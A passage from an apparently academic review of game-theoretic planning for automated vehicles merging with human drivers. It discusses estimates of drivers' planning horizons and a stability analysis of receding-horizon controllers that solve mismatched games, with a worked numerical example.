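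More importantly, a driver who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to abandon a plan unless something unexpected happens, whereas the driver in the yielding example, who looks two seconds ahead, abandons the plan as soon as another second comes into view. If a vehicle fits a discount factor to that driver, it will get a misleading value or wrongly estimate something else, such as the driver's dislike of braking. The vehicle could tell the two kinds of driver apart only by seeing the plan change, which may happen too late for the merge.

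Ozkan and Ma estimate a cut-off instead. They find how often horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds fit their driver best, then simulate the driver by drawing a horizon at random according to those frequencies. The root-mean-square difference between the simulated and recorded speeds was 1.28 metres per second. But their model has no second player, because the driver follows a car whose movements are given. A game-based planner could calculate the driver's response for each possible horizon and weight the results by probability, as Liu and colleagues' planner does with the roles of leader and follower. Neither Ozkan and Ma nor Armstrong and colleagues do this.

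It is also unclear whether people look more or less far ahead in difficult traffic. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they look further ahead when they merge or drive in heavy traffic, but the idea mentioned earlier, that busy surroundings leave less attention for planning, implies the opposite. The answer matters for merging because it determines whether a vehicle that learned a driver's horizon on an open road should lengthen or shorten that estimate at the ramp.

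### When each controller solves a different game

A vehicle and a driver with different horizons solve different games. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson, 2026) analyses controllers that also solve different games, because each uses its own true costs but an incorrect estimate of the other's. Each controller computes a Nash equilibrium over a short horizon, carries out the first action and then replans.

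Earlier researchers had proved that such systems are stable under certain conditions if all the controllers solve the same game. Stable here means that the system returns to the same resting point from any starting state. Yıldırım and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the games differ, even if each game meets the conditions. Their example has a single number x as its state:

x(t + 1) = 0.8 x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t)

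At each step, x is multiplied by 0.8 if neither controller acts, by 0.712 if both use the first game, and by 0.730 if both use the second. If each uses its own game, x is multiplied by 1.278 at each step, so it grows more than elevenfold in ten steps. It stops growing only when the controllers' predictions reach the limits on their actions.

Near the resting point, the first controller pushes x away from zero by 0.212x because it predicts that the second will push back by 0.300x. The second pushes x away from zero by 0.266x because it predicts that the first will push back by 0.336x. Neither pushes back, yet both predict at every step that x will shrink. Replanning doesn't help because each new plan contains the same mistake. This is a continuous version of the conflict between two leaders, in which each car relies on the other to give way.

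Yıldırım and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees stability with mismatched games. It applies to all the controllers together, not to each one separately. In a simulated market with two firms, they increased each firm's error about its rival's costs on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition guaranteed stability up to about 0.48, but the resting point didn't become unstable until about 0.84, so a system can fail the condition and still be stable.

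The analysis does not cover unequal horizons. All the controllers use the same horizon, three steps in both examples, and differ only in their beliefs about costs. A shorter horizon can't be represented as a different belief about costs, because the model uses the same cost function at every step, and a player who looks only two steps ahead has no costs in the third. The theorem also requires a system that settles down when nobody acts, and a car heading for the end of a ramp does not. Still, a vehicle that overestimates how far ahead the driver looks also relies on a correction that the driver isn't yet planning to make, so the same kind of failure seems possible.
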